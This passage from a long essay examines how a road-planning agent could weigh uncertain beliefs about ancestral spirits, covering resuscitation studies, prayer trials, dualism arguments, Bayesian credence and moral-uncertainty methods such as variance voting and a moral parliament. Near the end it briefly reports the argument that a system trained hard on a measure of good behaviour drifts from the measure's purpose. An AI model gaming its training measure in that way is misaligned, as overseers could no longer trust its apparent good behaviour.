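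Some researchers have looked for direct evidence among people resuscitated after their hearts stopped. A few such patients report floating near the ceiling and watching the doctors. *AWARE-AWAreness during REsuscitation* (Parnia, Spearpoint and colleagues, 2014) tested whether they could have seen anything from there. According to *AWARE NDE Studies*, an article in the Society for Psychical Research's Psi Encyclopedia, fifteen hospitals in Britain, the United States and Austria put up high shelves where staff were likely to resuscitate patients, each holding a picture that faced the ceiling. A patient who really looked down from above might be able to describe the picture without guessing.

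The researchers recorded 2,060 cardiac arrests and interviewed 140 survivors, 101 of them in detail. Of those 101, 9% had had a near-death experience, and two people recalled seeing and hearing their own resuscitation. One was too ill for further interviews. The other, a man of 57, described hearing a machine tell staff to shock him and seeing a bald, heavily built man in blue. Records confirmed that staff had used such a machine and that the man had been there. The researchers estimated that the patient had been aware for up to three minutes after his heart stopped. But 78% of the arrests, including those of both these patients, happened in rooms without a shelf, and the test produced no result.

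The man's story is weaker evidence than it first appears. He said that he recognised the man in blue when he saw him the next day, so the visit might have supplied some of the memory. *What happens in the brain when we die?* notes that the researchers did not explicitly exclude memories that patients had pieced together afterwards from expectations and prior knowledge. *Lapses of the Heart* adds that some areas of the brain may still receive blood soon after the heart stops, while others receive none, which would allow some brain activity to continue in those areas that do.

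In *AWAreness during REsuscitation*, Parnia, Keshavarz Shirazi and colleagues (2023) used a computer and headphones to present images and sounds to patients during resuscitation at 25 sites, and they monitored the brain's electrical activity. Of 567 patients, 53 survived and 28 completed interviews. Eleven had memories or perceptions that suggested consciousness, and six of these described what the researchers call a transcendent experience of death. Nobody identified the image. One person identified the sound, although the Psi Encyclopedia article says that nobody did. A partly conscious patient could have heard the sound through the headphones in the ordinary way.

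The failure to identify the image should barely change an agent's mind. In the first study, about 2% of those interviewed in detail described watching their resuscitation. If 2% of survivors can see from the ceiling, a sample of 28 would contain no such person about 57% of the time. A success would have been remarkable, but it would have shown only that people who were about to recover could perceive without their eyes. Concluding that anyone permanently survives death would have required a further step.

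The electrical recordings are more informative, showing activity consistent with consciousness as late as 35 to 60 minutes into resuscitation. Parnia and colleagues treat this activity as a possible marker of genuine lucidity. It also makes the experiences weaker evidence for minds without brains, because the patients' brains may have been working at the time. *The dying-moment dream hypothesis*, a 2026 paper, proposes that afterlife-like experiences are a last simulation by the dying brain. The recordings alone don't establish either view, because nobody can match a remembered tunnel or light to a particular minute of the recording.

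### Evidence about agents who respond

Spirits who answer requests should be easier to detect than souls who merely survive death. The largest well-known test concerned prayer to God. *Study of the Therapeutic Effects of Intercessory Prayer (STEP)* (Benson, Dusek and colleagues, 2006) randomly divided 1,802 heart-bypass patients at six American hospitals into three groups. Members of two Catholic groups and one Protestant group received the first name and last initial of each patient assigned to prayer. They prayed for 14 days, starting the night before surgery, and included a request for a quick recovery without complications. Nurses who did not know which group each patient was in then checked the records for complications within 30 days of surgery.

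| What patients learned | Prayer from the study | Patients with a complication |
|---|---|---|
| They might or might not receive prayer | Yes | 315 of 604 (52%) |
| They might or might not receive prayer | No | 304 of 597 (51%) |
| They would receive prayer | Yes | 352 of 601 (59%) |

Among patients who did not know whether strangers were praying for them, the prayers made no detectable difference. Benson and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a fall of ten percentage points in the complication rate. A rough calculation from the observed rates suggests that the result is more than a thousand times as likely if the prayers did nothing as if they had that effect. Of four earlier trials with cardiac patients, two found a benefit, but critics questioned their methods. The other two found no effect but were too small to rule one out.

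Patients who knew about the prayers did worse than those who were unsure. Benson and colleagues had no clear explanation and said the difference could be due to chance. In a Harvard Gazette article (2006), Dusek reported raised adrenaline in patients who knew that strangers were praying for them, and suggested that the researchers might have put them under stress. Chance and stress are both more plausible than God punishing patients for knowing about the prayers, so an unexpected result does not automatically favour a supernatural hypothesis.

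An agent can learn much less from the trial about whether God answers prayers in general. At least 95% of the patients in each group expected friends, relatives or fellow worshippers to pray for them, so the trial compared some prayer with slightly more. The people praying had no contact with the patients, which was unusual for them. Before the results, Dusek, Sherwood and colleagues (2002) stated in *Study of the therapeutic effects of intercessory prayer (STEP)* that the trial was not designed to determine whether God exists or responds to prayer. Its results would have been different if God answered every sincere request in the same way, but they could have occurred if God weighs each case for reasons of his own.

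The trial is even weaker evidence about the burial ground, because strangers in Minnesota praying to God are a poor substitute for grandchildren addressing their grandparents. If the villagers believe that ancestors send floods when someone neglects the graves, the agent could compare floods in years of neglect with floods in other years. It would have to allow for the possibility that people neglect graves when times are already bad. But some beliefs about ancestors would be consistent with any result, because people may also hold that ancestors act when they choose and dislike being tested.

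### Arguments about an immaterial mind

Philosophers argue about whether the mind is immaterial mainly without experiments. The best-known recent argument for dualism comes from David Chalmers. *Notes on Daniel Stoljar's “The Conceivability Argument and Two Conceptions* (2008) lays it out in steps:

1. I can conceive of a zombie twin, physically identical to me but without conscious experience.
2. If I can conceive of such a twin, it is possible.
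3. If it is possible, physicalism is false.
4. So physicalism is false.

The third step rests on the idea that if the physical facts were all the facts, copying them would copy everything, including the experience. So if a physical copy without experience is possible, experience is something beyond the physical facts.

The most common physicalist reply accepts that people can conceive of zombies but denies that this shows they are possible. Someone in 1700 could conceive of water without hydrogen, but such water is impossible because water is H₂O. Experience might likewise be a state of the brain, although nobody can see this just by thinking about it. Chalmers answers that the person in 1700 was imagining something that looked and tasted like water, and such a liquid is possible even though it would not be water. But anything that feels like pain is pain, so physicalists can't explain the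 zombie in the same way. Many physicalists reply that people have two very different ways of thinking about the same brain state, from the inside and from the outside, and that this difference makes it seem like two things.

Daniel Stoljar attacks the argument by distinguishing two meanings of "physical". A property is physical in the first sense if physical theory describes it, and in the second if it belongs to the full inner nature of ordinary objects, some of which physics may leave out. A twin that matched me only in what physics describes might lack experience, but that would not refute physicalism in the second sense. To conceive of a twin that matched me in every physical respect, I would have to know what those respects are, and I may not.

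An agent can turn such a debate into a credence by estimating how probable each step of the argument is. Suppose, for illustration, that it gives 0.6 to the first step, 0.4 to the second given the first, and 0.9 to the third given both. The probability that all three are true is then about 0.22. The agent's credence that physicalism is false must be at least that high, and it may be higher because physicalism could be false for other reasons. Philosophers would disagree mostly about the second step.

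Chalmers's argument is only for property dualism, the view that mental properties differ from physical ones. Zimmerman (2005), in *Dualism in the Philosophy of Mind*, distinguishes this view from belief in a soul. Giving property dualism a sizeable probability would therefore add very little to the case that ancestral spirits exist.

The claim that a soul moves the body is more testable, because the soul would have to cause something in the brain that physical causes alone would not. For this reason, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism and Mind* lists the conservation of energy among the scientific objections to dualism. No one has reliably recorded such an effect, though current instruments could easily miss a small one in a brain with tens of billions of neurons.

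### Claims that evidence cannot move

If an observation is equally probable whether or not a hypothesis is true, Bayes' theorem leaves the credence in that hypothesis unchanged. Several of the claims at issue have versions that no observation by a living person could make more or less probable. A zombie would be physically identical to its conscious twin and behave the same way, so no test of behaviour or brain activity could tell them apart. A God who judges people only after death makes no difference to what anyone sees before then. The same is true of a spirit that simply lives in a river, though the claim that it floods the valley when insulted could be tested.

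The claim that matters most to the decision about the road is also of this kind. The ancestors might lie in the ground, know about the diggers and suffer, without ever doing anything the living could notice. An agent's credence in such ancestors comes entirely from its prior.

Suppose the agent starts with a credence of 1% in ancestor spirits who visibly intervene, 1% in silent ones and 98% in none. If overwhelming evidence then rules out intervention, its credence in silent spirits rises to about 1.01%. Its credence in ancestor spirits of any kind has roughly halved, and more evidence of the same sort will not reduce it further. Bayesian reasoning therefore allows believers to retreat from a claim that has failed a test to one that cannot be tested, although people sometimes call this cheating. But believers may keep only the credence that the silent version had to begin with, plus a proportionate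 share of what the failed version lost.

A planner therefore has to choose a prior. Two agents with the same complete evidence could reasonably give probabilities that differ by a factor of a thousand that the silent ancestors exist, and no evidence they could find would reduce the difference.

### Widespread belief as evidence

The agent can also count as evidence the fact that a great many people believe in souls or spirits. In Cicero's *On the Nature of the Gods*, written in 45 BCE, an Epicurean argues that gods must exist because people everywhere believe in them without anyone having imposed the belief. Philosophers call this the argument from common consent. Linda Zagzebski has defended a modern form of it. She argues that we each trust our own faculties before we have any proof that they are reliable, and since other people's faculties are much like ours, we have some reason to trust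 their beliefs too.

In Bayesian terms, a person's belief is evidence for a claim if she is more likely to hold it when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose each person is 1.01 times as likely to believe in spirits if spirits exist. If a thousand believers formed their beliefs independently, together they would multiply the odds that spirits exist by 1.01 to the power of 1,000, or about 21,000. If they all learned the belief from the same teacher, only the teacher's belief would count as evidence, and the odds would rise by 1%.

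Most religious belief is much closer to the second case. People usually learn it from their parents, and neighbours who belong to different religions can differ sharply about ancestors, as Hindus and Muslims do in Bangladesh. An agent should therefore count separate traditions, of which there are far fewer than believers. Agreement is stronger evidence when the traditions had little contact. For example, people in West Africa and the Andes honoured ancestors as active members of the community long before Europeans connected the two regions.

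Such agreement could still have a common cause. The psychologist Justin Barrett argues that humans detect agents too readily because, for our ancestors, mistaking the wind for a predator was less dangerous than missing a real one. If that tendency produces belief in spirits whether or not spirits exist, then even the beliefs of isolated societies are not independent evidence. Barrett, who is a Christian, does not think this disproves the beliefs. People also share the same kind of eyes, and that is no reason to doubt that trees exist. But we have many ways to check whether people would see a tree that was not there, and almost none to check whether they would perceive a spirit that was not there.

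The agent also has to count the people who disbelieve, and believers disagree with one another. A Catholic who expects heaven and a Hindu who expects rebirth both support the claim that people survive death, but each one's belief is evidence against the details of the other's. Common consent therefore supports the general claim of survival more than the claim that the dead live in a particular piece of ground. A reasonable agent might raise its credence in survival somewhat on this basis, but keep it well below the share of people who believe in it.

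### Is a probability the right form?

So far this section has treated the villagers' belief as a hypothesis with a probability. Some philosophers and anthropologists think this misunderstands what the villagers are doing when they speak of their ancestors.

The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen argues in *Religious Credence Is Not Factual Belief* (2014) that people commonly hold religious ideas with a different attitude from the one they have toward ordinary facts. He calls this attitude "religious credence", though he does not mean a degree of belief. A factual belief operates in every setting, guides what a person infers and imagines, and gives way to contrary evidence. For example, someone who believes a bridge is out will not drive over it on any occasion. Religious credences, according to Van Leeuwen, tend to become active in particular settings such as rituals. People elaborate on them freely,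 defer to special authorities about them, and think it good to hold them.

In one of the studies he uses, Rita Astuti and Paul Harris asked Vezo people in rural Madagascar which of a man's capacities continue after his death. Participants said that more capacities continue if they had first heard a story about his tomb and the ancestors than if the story was only about his death. If the villagers are similar, the agent might get different answers about the ancestors at the graveside and at the clinic, and neither answer would have to be the villagers' "real" credence.

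This would weaken the argument from common consent considerably, because people who express loyalty to their ancestors are not reporting a fact, however many of them there are. It has less force against the agent's own credence. Whether anyone in the ground can suffer is a factual question, even if the villagers never treat it as one, and an agent that hedges is uncertain about the answer. The Vezo result also has a more ordinary explanation, which is that people's confidence in many things, including facts, shifts with what they have just heard.

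The anthropologists' objection goes further. Marisol de la Cadena, in *Indigenous Cosmopolitics in the Andes* (2010), describes a protest in Peru against a proposed mine near the mountain Ausangate. Environmentalists wanted to protect land and pasture, while her friend Nazario Turpo feared that Ausangate itself would be angry and might kill people. De la Cadena argues that calling this a cultural belief about a mountain already assumes that the mountain is really a mass of rock that some people see differently. On this view, an agent that gives Ausangate's anger a probability of 0.001 makes the same assumption more politely. It calculates within the officials' ontology and admits the mountain's anger only as a guess.

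The objection is right that the agent chooses which hypotheses to list, which terms to use, and what to treat as the default. The arithmetic can hide these choices, and an AI that learned these habits mostly from the officials' side would not notice that it was choosing. But a planner still has to decide where the road goes, and one who refuses to compare ontologies will still act on one of them. Saying that the ancestors exist "for the villagers" might also offend them more than a low probability would, because when they told the officials that the road would hurt their ancestors, they meant that the officials were wrong to think otherwise. David Graeber, an anthropologist who also worked in Madagascar, replied to colleagues with similar views that the people he knew there often said they did not really understand the powers they dealt with. They were expressing uncertainty, and assigning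 a probability is at least an attempt to represent it.

Ryan (2024), in *Credo in unam credentiam*, defends the more general claim that religious beliefs are beliefs in the standard sense. He compares beliefs by their content, their function and whether they aim at truth. Religious beliefs differ in content from a belief that it is raining, but so does every other belief. Their function may differ too, since a belief in heaven can help someone belong to a community. Yet a man who takes an umbrella because he thinks it is raining is acting on how he takes the world to be, and so is a woman who tries to live well because she thinks there is a heaven. Ryan adds that people hold beliefs more or less strongly, which is what credences are meant to capture.

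His account fits the villagers' objection to the road better than Van Leeuwen's does, because the objection makes sense only if there is something there to disturb. But a credence may not capture their whole attitude. A villager may privately doubt that her grandmother is in the ground and still think it shameful to act on this doubt, and she would not want an AI to treat it as permission to dig.

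## Weighing an action when it is uncertain what exists

Once the agent has a credence, it still has to get from there to a choice of route. The standard rule is expected value, applied to hypotheses about what exists as well as about what will happen. For an action *a* and hypotheses *h*,

V(*a*) = Σ P(*h*) × V(*a* | *h*)

Here P(*h*) is the agent's credence in a hypothesis, and V(*a* | *h*) is the value of the action if that hypothesis is true.

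### The burial ground in numbers

Suppose the direct road saves 10 units compared with the detour, in whatever unit the planner uses to add up money, time and welfare. The distress of living people costs 4 of these units. If the ancestors exist and would mind the digging, the harm to them costs a further *L*. Take the detour as the zero point, and let *p* be the agent's credence that there are such ancestors. The direct road is then worth

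10 − 4 − *pL* = 6 − *pL*

and the detour is better whenever *p* is greater than 6/*L*.

| Harm to the ancestors if they exist (*L*) | Credence above which the detour is better |
|---|---|
| 5 | none |
| 10 | 60% |
| 100 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.06% |

If *L* is below 6, even an agent that is certain the ancestors exist should build the direct road. If the distress of the living exceeded 10, the detour would be better at any credence, even zero. If neither condition holds, an agent can think the ancestors very unlikely to exist and still choose the detour. At a credence of 2% and an *L* of 1,000, the expected harm from the direct road is 20 units, which outweighs its net saving of 6. Road builders already reason this way about a small chance of hitting a gas main.

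The sum so far leaves out spirits who would welcome the road, perhaps for their descendants' sake. Some of the dead may not even mind the digging. In the highlands of Madagascar, families open their tombs every few years, wrap the dead in fresh shrouds and dance with them, and they say the dead enjoy it. Let *q* be the agent's credence in spirits who would gain *L* from the direct road. That road is now worth 6 − *pL* + *qL*, so the detour is better only if

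*p* − *q* > 6/*L*

With an *L* of 1,000 and a *p* of 1%, the detour is clearly better when *q* is zero. If *q* is 0.5%, the difference between *p* and *q* is 0.5%, which is below the 0.6% threshold, so the direct road is better.

The agent needs a reason to think that spirits would mind the road, as well as a reason to think that they exist. An agent could be fairly confident that a spirit lives in a river and have no idea whether it would object to a bridge or welcome it. The villagers' testimony is a reason to think the spirits would mind, because it concerns this ground and these ancestors. In the variant of the case with no villagers and no records, the agent has little to go on except that most peoples dislike strangers digging up their graves.

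### No observation fixes *L*

Engineers can estimate the 10 from surveys and past contracts. The 4 is harder to estimate, but researchers can interview people whose family graves were disturbed by earlier roads. The credence rests on at least some evidence and argument. But nobody has ever observed how much a disturbed ancestor suffers, and even proof that the ancestors exist would not show how much.

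The agent could try to estimate *L* by adding up the harm to each of the dead. Say there are 200 graves. If the dead would be annoyed for a week and then get used to the traffic, the harm might be 0.1 units each, for a total of 20. If they would suffer for centuries, it might be 100 units each, or 20,000 in total. The threshold is 30% on the low estimate and 0.03% on the high one, so a disagreement about *L* can matter as much as a thousandfold disagreement about the probability that the ancestors exist.

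When an agent averages its estimates of *L*, the high one dominates. An agent that gives a 90% probability to an *L* of 20 and 10% to an *L* of 20,000 has an expected *L* of 2,018, and 2,000 of that comes from the estimate it considers less likely. Its credence threshold is about 0.3%. If *L* had no upper limit, any credence above zero would meet the threshold, which creates other difficulties.

The villagers' choices are probably the best guide available. If they would give up a clinic worth 50 units to keep the ground intact, the agent learns something about how serious they think the harm is. But their choice also reflects their own grief, which the agent has already counted. And once they know that a higher *L* will move the road, they have a motive to name a higher one.

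### Whether there is a common scale

Subtracting *pL* from 6 makes sense only if both numbers are in the same units. They may be, depending on what the villagers and the officials disagree about. If they agree that suffering is bad whoever suffers, and disagree only about whether there is anyone in the ground to suffer, the same units work under both hypotheses. It is still difficult to compare an ancestor's pain with a driver's lost hour, as it is with a bat's pain.

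But many beliefs about what exists come with values. If the ground is sacred, digging it up may be a desecration, and there is no obvious way to weigh desecration against road costs. Philosophers face the same difficulty under moral uncertainty, when someone is unsure which moral theory is right and the theories share no common unit. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) compares several ways to decide in that situation, using the example of Kira, who is choosing dinner. She would enjoy pork pie most, then linguine with clams, then lentil curry. She has a 40% credence that only human welfare matters, which favours the pie. She has 30% in a view that also counts pigs but not clams, which favours the linguine, and 10% in a view that counts all animals, which favours the curry. The remaining 20% is in a rule that forbids pork and permits the other two dishes.

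If Kira follows the theory she finds most probable, she eats the pie. If she chooses the dish most likely to be permissible, she eats the linguine, which has a 50% chance. If she maximises expected choiceworthiness, the counterpart of expected value, she also considers how wrong each dish would be if a given theory were true. Newberry and Ord think this rule would plausibly lead her to the curry. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend it in their book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020).

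Each method can be applied to the road. An agent that acts only on its most probable ontology ignores the ancestors if that ontology excludes them, but which ontology is most probable can depend on how the agent divides up the alternatives. Suppose it is 90% sure that there are no ancestral spirits, but splits this credence evenly among ten versions of physicalism. Each version gets 9%, so the agent acts on the single hypothesis that the ancestors exist, which has 10%. Newberry and Ord make the same objection using ten versions of utilitarianism. Choosing the route most likely to be right avoids this problem, but the agent then takes the direct road whenever *p* is below one half, whether the digging would annoy the ancestors or torment them.

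### Giving every hypothesis the same influence

If the theories' values have no common unit, the agent can rescale them so that no theory gains influence merely from having large numbers. Variance normalisation rescales each theory's values so that they all have the same variance, a measure of spread. The agent then weights the rescaled values by its credence in each theory. Newberry and Ord report that Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues found this the most promising of the rescaling methods.

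The method removes *L* from the choice between the two routes. The direct road is 6 units better than the detour if there are no ancestors, and *L* − 6 units worse if there are. Rescaling makes these two gaps the same size, so the agent takes the detour only if its credence in the ancestors is above 50%.

The threshold falls if the agent rescales over many decisions together. Suppose it plans ten roads, and nine of them involve no graves and a 6-unit difference between two routes on either hypothesis. If the agent averages the variance over all ten decisions, the threshold at the burial ground is about 24%, whether *L* is 100 or 1,000. The threshold now depends on how rarely the ancestors' interests conflict with the cheaper route. That is easier to find out than *L*, but it is strange for the decision to depend on it.

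The rescaling seems to be a mistake when the disagreement is purely factual. Suppose a crew is about to blow up an old building, and there is a 1% chance that someone is asleep inside. No one would shrink the value of that person's life to give the two hypotheses equal stakes. More is at stake if the building is occupied, just as more is at stake if the ancestors exist, provided they can suffer. Variance normalisation therefore applies to rival ontologies only where they also involve different values, as with a desecration.

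### Agents that put theories to the vote

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, tried out such methods on simple AI agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. They point out that the obvious reward, the credence-weighted sum of each theory's values, gives undue weight to a theory whose values happen to be in millionths of a unit, which makes the numbers larger. So they built two systems meant to let credence alone determine a theory's influence.

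In the system they call Nash voting, a separate sub-agent represents each theory. All sub-agents get the same budget of votes for an episode and spend it for or against the available actions. The system multiplies the votes by the credences and carries out the action with the highest total. Variance voting leaves the sub-agents no room for tactics. It calculates how much future value each action has according to each theory, *Q*ᵢ(*a*), and scores the action as

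Σ *C*ᵢ × (*Q*ᵢ(*a*) − *μ*ᵢ) / *σ*ᵢ

where *C*ᵢ is the credence in theory *i*, *μ*ᵢ is the average over the actions, and *σ*ᵢ² is the variance over the actions, averaged over the situations the agent meets.

The agents moved around small grids based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit *X* people unless the agent stands on a switch that diverts it toward one bystander. The two theories were a utilitarianism that counts all harm and a deontology that counts only harm the agent causes. Under Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence always won, however large *X* was, because both sub-agents learned to use their whole voting budget on the only decision they had. When the agents faced two trolley problems on a single budget, without knowing how serious the second would be, they saved votes if little was at stake in the first. Variance voting responded to the stakes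 even in a single problem.

Another grid included a compromise option. The agent could do nothing and let the trolley hit *X* people, divert it toward two people, or push a large man in front of it. Pushing the man was the best option under utilitarianism and the worst under deontology, while diverting the trolley was in the middle. Nash voting almost never led the agent to divert the trolley. Variance voting did when the credences in the two theories were fairly close, and more often as *X* increased.

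Variance voting also had a fault, which Ecoffet and Lehman showed by adding a "doomsday" action that would harm a great many people and was terrible on both theories. No agent chose it, but in many cases adding it changed the result from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. The doomsday action had spread out the utilitarian values more than the deontological ones, so after rescaling, the utilitarian difference between diverting and doing nothing counted for less.

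The same thing would happen at the burial ground if someone added a third route, straight through the inhabited village, that would do 300 units of harm whether or not the ancestors exist. Nobody would choose this route, but with *L* at 100, adding it lowers the threshold for the detour from 50% to about 5%. That is close to the 6% in the original calculation, because the two hypotheses now share one very large harm, which acts as a common unit. A planner might therefore look for harms that both sides would measure in the same way. However, whoever draws up the list of options can also change where the road goes by adding a route that nobody would choose.

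### A parliament of hypotheses

Newberry and Ord prefer a bargaining model, a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. Bostrom (2009) had offered the parliament as a metaphor. The delegates negotiate and vote in the belief that a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. The option with the most votes actually wins, but because the delegates expect a lottery, even a large majority has a reason to make concessions to a small minority.

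Suppose the agent has a 3% credence that the ancestors exist and gives their delegates three of the hundred seats. The other 97 delegates want the direct road, which they value at 6 units more than the detour. They think they have a 3% chance of losing those 6 units, so they would give up as much as 0.18 units to remove the risk. The ancestors' delegates expect to lose, so they would accept any arrangement that spared the ancestors more than about 3% of the harm. Both sides should therefore agree to move the oldest graves by hand if doing so reduces the road's value by 0.1 units and prevents a tenth of the harm.

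*L* has almost no influence on this bargain, since the seats depend only on credence, so the ancestors' delegates can't get more by claiming a greater harm. If the parliament decides several roads together, they can trade their votes on other roads for votes on this one. Newberry and Ord see the limited influence of stakes as an advantage over expected value, which can let a theory with enormous stakes determine the decision. They also think the parliament is better at finding compromises.

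It has a serious theoretical flaw, because its choices can go round in a circle. Suppose one third of the delegates rank the direct road first, the detour second and a tunnel third. Another third prefer the detour, then the tunnel, then the direct road, and the last third prefer the tunnel, then the direct road, then the detour. In separate votes the direct road beats the detour, the detour beats the tunnel, and the tunnel beats the direct road, each by two to one. Deciding everything in one session would avoid the problem, but no one could work out the result of a session that covered a lifetime of decisions.

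The villagers could object to how the parliament's seats are allocated, as they could to hedging in general, because the allocation depends on the agent's credence rather than theirs. The demolition example applies to the parliament too. If the only uncertainty is whether someone is in the ground, it is odd to limit that person's protection to what three delegates can get by bargaining.

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, propose a parliament of actual AI systems. They worry that a powerful AI might be convinced by an argument that evolution gave people their values for reasons unconnected with truth, and so abandon values it should have kept. They would therefore give power only to a group of AIs with different outlooks, and let the group act only when a large share of its members agree. In their example, three copies of a language model, trained to reason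 as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality, vote on whether to kill a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget, and one vote against is enough to stop the killing. They describe this as a possible test and report no results.

If such a group needed a unanimous vote, one member who believed in ancestral spirits could block the direct road, whatever the values of *p* and *L*. But another member might believe that the hill has a guardian spirit, and block the detour. Dale and Saad acknowledge that a large parliament that needs consensus might do nothing, and that their approach loses much of its appeal where delay is dangerous. For the burial ground, delay is mostly the safer mistake, since the government can build a road next year but cannot undo the digging. That changes if people are dying on the way to a distant hospital.

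### The Catholic argument from doubt

Catholic theologians were debating how to act under moral uncertainty in the sixteenth century, some four hundred years before analytic philosophers took up the subject. Their church has also applied such reasoning to a question about souls. The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith's *Declaration on Procured Abortion* (1974) condemns abortion from conception, but one of its notes expressly leaves open when the soul arrives. According to the note, some authors think the soul is present from the first instant, others think it cannot come before implantation, and science cannot decide because an immortal soul is outside its field. In the Middle Ages, most theologians put the soul's arrival some weeks after conception and set lighter penalties for abortions before that point, though they still considered early abortion a grave fault.

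The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith gives two reasons why its condemnation of abortion does not depend on when the soul arrives. The first is that even an embryo without a soul would be a human life preparing to receive one. The second is that if the soul's presence is merely probable, anyone who destroys the embryo risks killing a person, and "it is objectively a grave sin to dare to risk murder". *Evangelium Vitae* (1995), an encyclical by Pope John Paul II, states the second argument more strongly, holding that "the mere probability that a human person is involved would suffice" to justify an absolute prohibition.

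The declaration hedges without using expected value. It acknowledges that continuing a pregnancy may endanger a woman's health or life, but denies that any such reason could justify an abortion. So once the soul's presence is probable enough to count, neither the exact probability nor the harm from continuing the pregnancy affects the conclusion. An agent that treated the burial ground this way would take the detour no matter how much harm or expense it caused.

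It is not entirely clear how much probability is enough. In Catholic moral theology, an opinion is traditionally called "probable" if serious reasons or authorities support it, even if it is not more likely than not. The note adds that one can never prove the soul's absence, but that can't be sufficient by itself, because it is also true of a carrot. There must be some positive reason to suspect a soul, and the theologians think the embryo's continuous development into a person provides one.

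The precedent is also easier than the burial ground in one respect, because the declaration's audience already agrees that killing an innocent person with a soul is murder. Only the presence of the soul is in doubt, so *L* does not have to be guessed. In the burial ground case, it is uncertain both whether the ancestors are present and how much harm the action would do if they are.

### Secular versions and an objection

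Similar arguments apply when the uncertainty is about whether a being has the moral status of a person, rather than whether it has a soul. Ted Lockhart proposed in *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000) that people should choose the action most likely to be morally right, which in many cases counts against abortion, since few moral views condemn continuing a pregnancy. Dan Moller argued more cautiously in *Abortion and Moral Risk* (2011) that even someone who has examined and rejected all the arguments against abortion might be mistaken, and that this risk is itself a reason against abortion, though other reasons may outweigh it. *Practical ethics given moral uncertainty* (2012), a post on an Oxford ethics blog, applies the reasoning to meat. On this reasoning, killing animals for food is reckless even if it is probably permissible, because if it is wrong, it is about as wrong as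 murder, and nothing comparably important is gained by it.

Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, replies that moral recklessness is not a kind of wrongdoing. He accepts that a baker acts wrongly if she puts a powder that might be harmful into a cake, even if the powder turns out to be sweetener. But he thinks that if eating meat is in fact permissible, a woman who eats it does nothing wrong, even if she is unsure whether it is permissible. He argues that a good person cares about particular things, such as her friends' health. Someone who avoids meat only to avoid wrongdoing, whatever wrongdoing turns out to be, has a rather unattractive motive, which the philosopher Michael Smith called moral fetishism.

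Harman (2015) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*. She argues that if people ought to act on their moral credences, then someone convinced of a terrible moral view would be blameless for acting on it, and that such a person is not blameless. In *Moral Hedging and Responding to Reasons*, Hicks answers the charge that moral hedging is fetishistic. She argues that hedging can be an appropriate response to moral reasons, on a plausible account of the reasons that apply to imperfectly informed people.

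Whether or not Weatherson is right, his objection does little to weaken the calculation for the burial ground. Like the baker, the agent there is unsure whether it will hurt someone, in this case by digging. If it takes the detour, it does so to avoid hurting them, and it doesn't need to think about wrongdoing in general. The objection would apply if the agent knew that the ancestors were there and doubted only whether the interests of the dead matter. Oddly, this means that the religious form of the argument about abortion is better protected from the objection than the secular form, because whether a soul is present is a question about what exists, while whether an embryo without a soul has the status of a person is mostly a moral question.

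### How much hedging would demand

A harder objection to hedging in the burial ground case is that the agent would then have to hedge almost everywhere. People have believed in spirits of rivers, trees, crossroads and houses, and in gods who forbid beef, pork, images, or work on certain days. Suppose an agent gives one such belief a credence of 1% and sets the possible harm, *L*, at 1,000 units. It would then give up to 10 units to avoid the harm. If it did the same for a few hundred such beliefs, it would find it hard to build a road, cook a meal or choose a day to work.

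Opposing hypotheses can partly offset each other. The detour might offend a guardian spirit of the hill, and one god might require the images that another forbids. Where the agent has no more reason to expect harm than benefit, *p* − *q* is close to zero and the agent can ignore the matter. But many prohibitions have no opposing requirement. Hardly any religion requires people to eat pork, so an agent reasoning this way while ordering food for a government canteen would probably never order pork.

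A supporter of hedging can accept this result, since a demanding duty may still be a duty. The 1974 declaration likewise says that faithfulness to divine law sometimes calls for heroism. It is reasonable to ask this of believers who bear the burden themselves, but an AI that plans roads would impose the burden of its caution on other people, many of whom would consider the danger imaginary.

### Two cheaper policies

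The agent can avoid most of these costs if it hedges only where hedging is cheap. Suppose its credence in the ancestors is 0.1% and *L* is 1,000. The expected harm is 1 unit, so the direct road still wins by 5. But a precaution that would prevent half of the harm is worth up to half a unit. For that price the contractors might let the elders hold a rite before the work begins, dig by hand near the graves, or shift the road a few metres. In general, a precaution that costs *c* and prevents a share *s* of the harm is worth taking if

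*psL* > *c*

*L* is as uncertain here as before, but a mistake about it now loses half a unit instead of 6. The rite would probably also comfort the villagers, and if the reduction in their distress outweighed the burden of holding the rite, it would be worth holding even at a credence of zero.

Hundreds of cheap precautions can still be expensive in total. The agent also has to ask what would count as a precaution, because the villagers may believe that a careful disturbance is as bad as a careless one. In that case *s* is zero and the contractors would be paying for a purely symbolic measure.

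The other policy concerns the design of the AI. Worley (2018), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, starts from the idea that believing an unsafe design will work is far worse than rejecting a design that would have worked. Every philosophical assumption in a design adds a way for it to fail, so designers should make as few as they can. When they have to make one, they should choose the assumption that would do the least damage if it were false.

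Worley applies this to the question of whether there are moral facts. Alice wants to be the only one who eats cake, and Bob wants to be the only one who eats pie, so an AI could easily satisfy both. But suppose the AI assumes the Golden Rule is a moral fact, meaning that people should treat others as they want to be treated. Because Alice wants others not to eat cake, the AI may conclude that she doesn't really want any either, and leave her with nothing. An AI that assumes there are no moral facts does better here but could miss them if they exist. Worley recommends an AI that makes neither assumption and can learn.

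The recommendation carries over fairly well to spirits. An AI built on the assumption that ancestral spirits exist might overrule the villagers based on what it thinks their ancestors want. If its builders instead made it certain that there are no such spirits, no evidence could correct it. An AI built without either assumption can work whether or not the spirits exist.

But counting assumptions is not enough to choose a design, as Worley's other example shows. It concerns whether advanced AI will have a mind, and the paper recommends the riskier assumption, that the AI is conscious. Assuming it has no mind seems safer at first, because methods that work on a system's code and behaviour should work whether or not it has one. But Worley argues that those methods will probably fail, because a system trained hard on any measure of good behaviour tends to drift away from what the measure was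 for.

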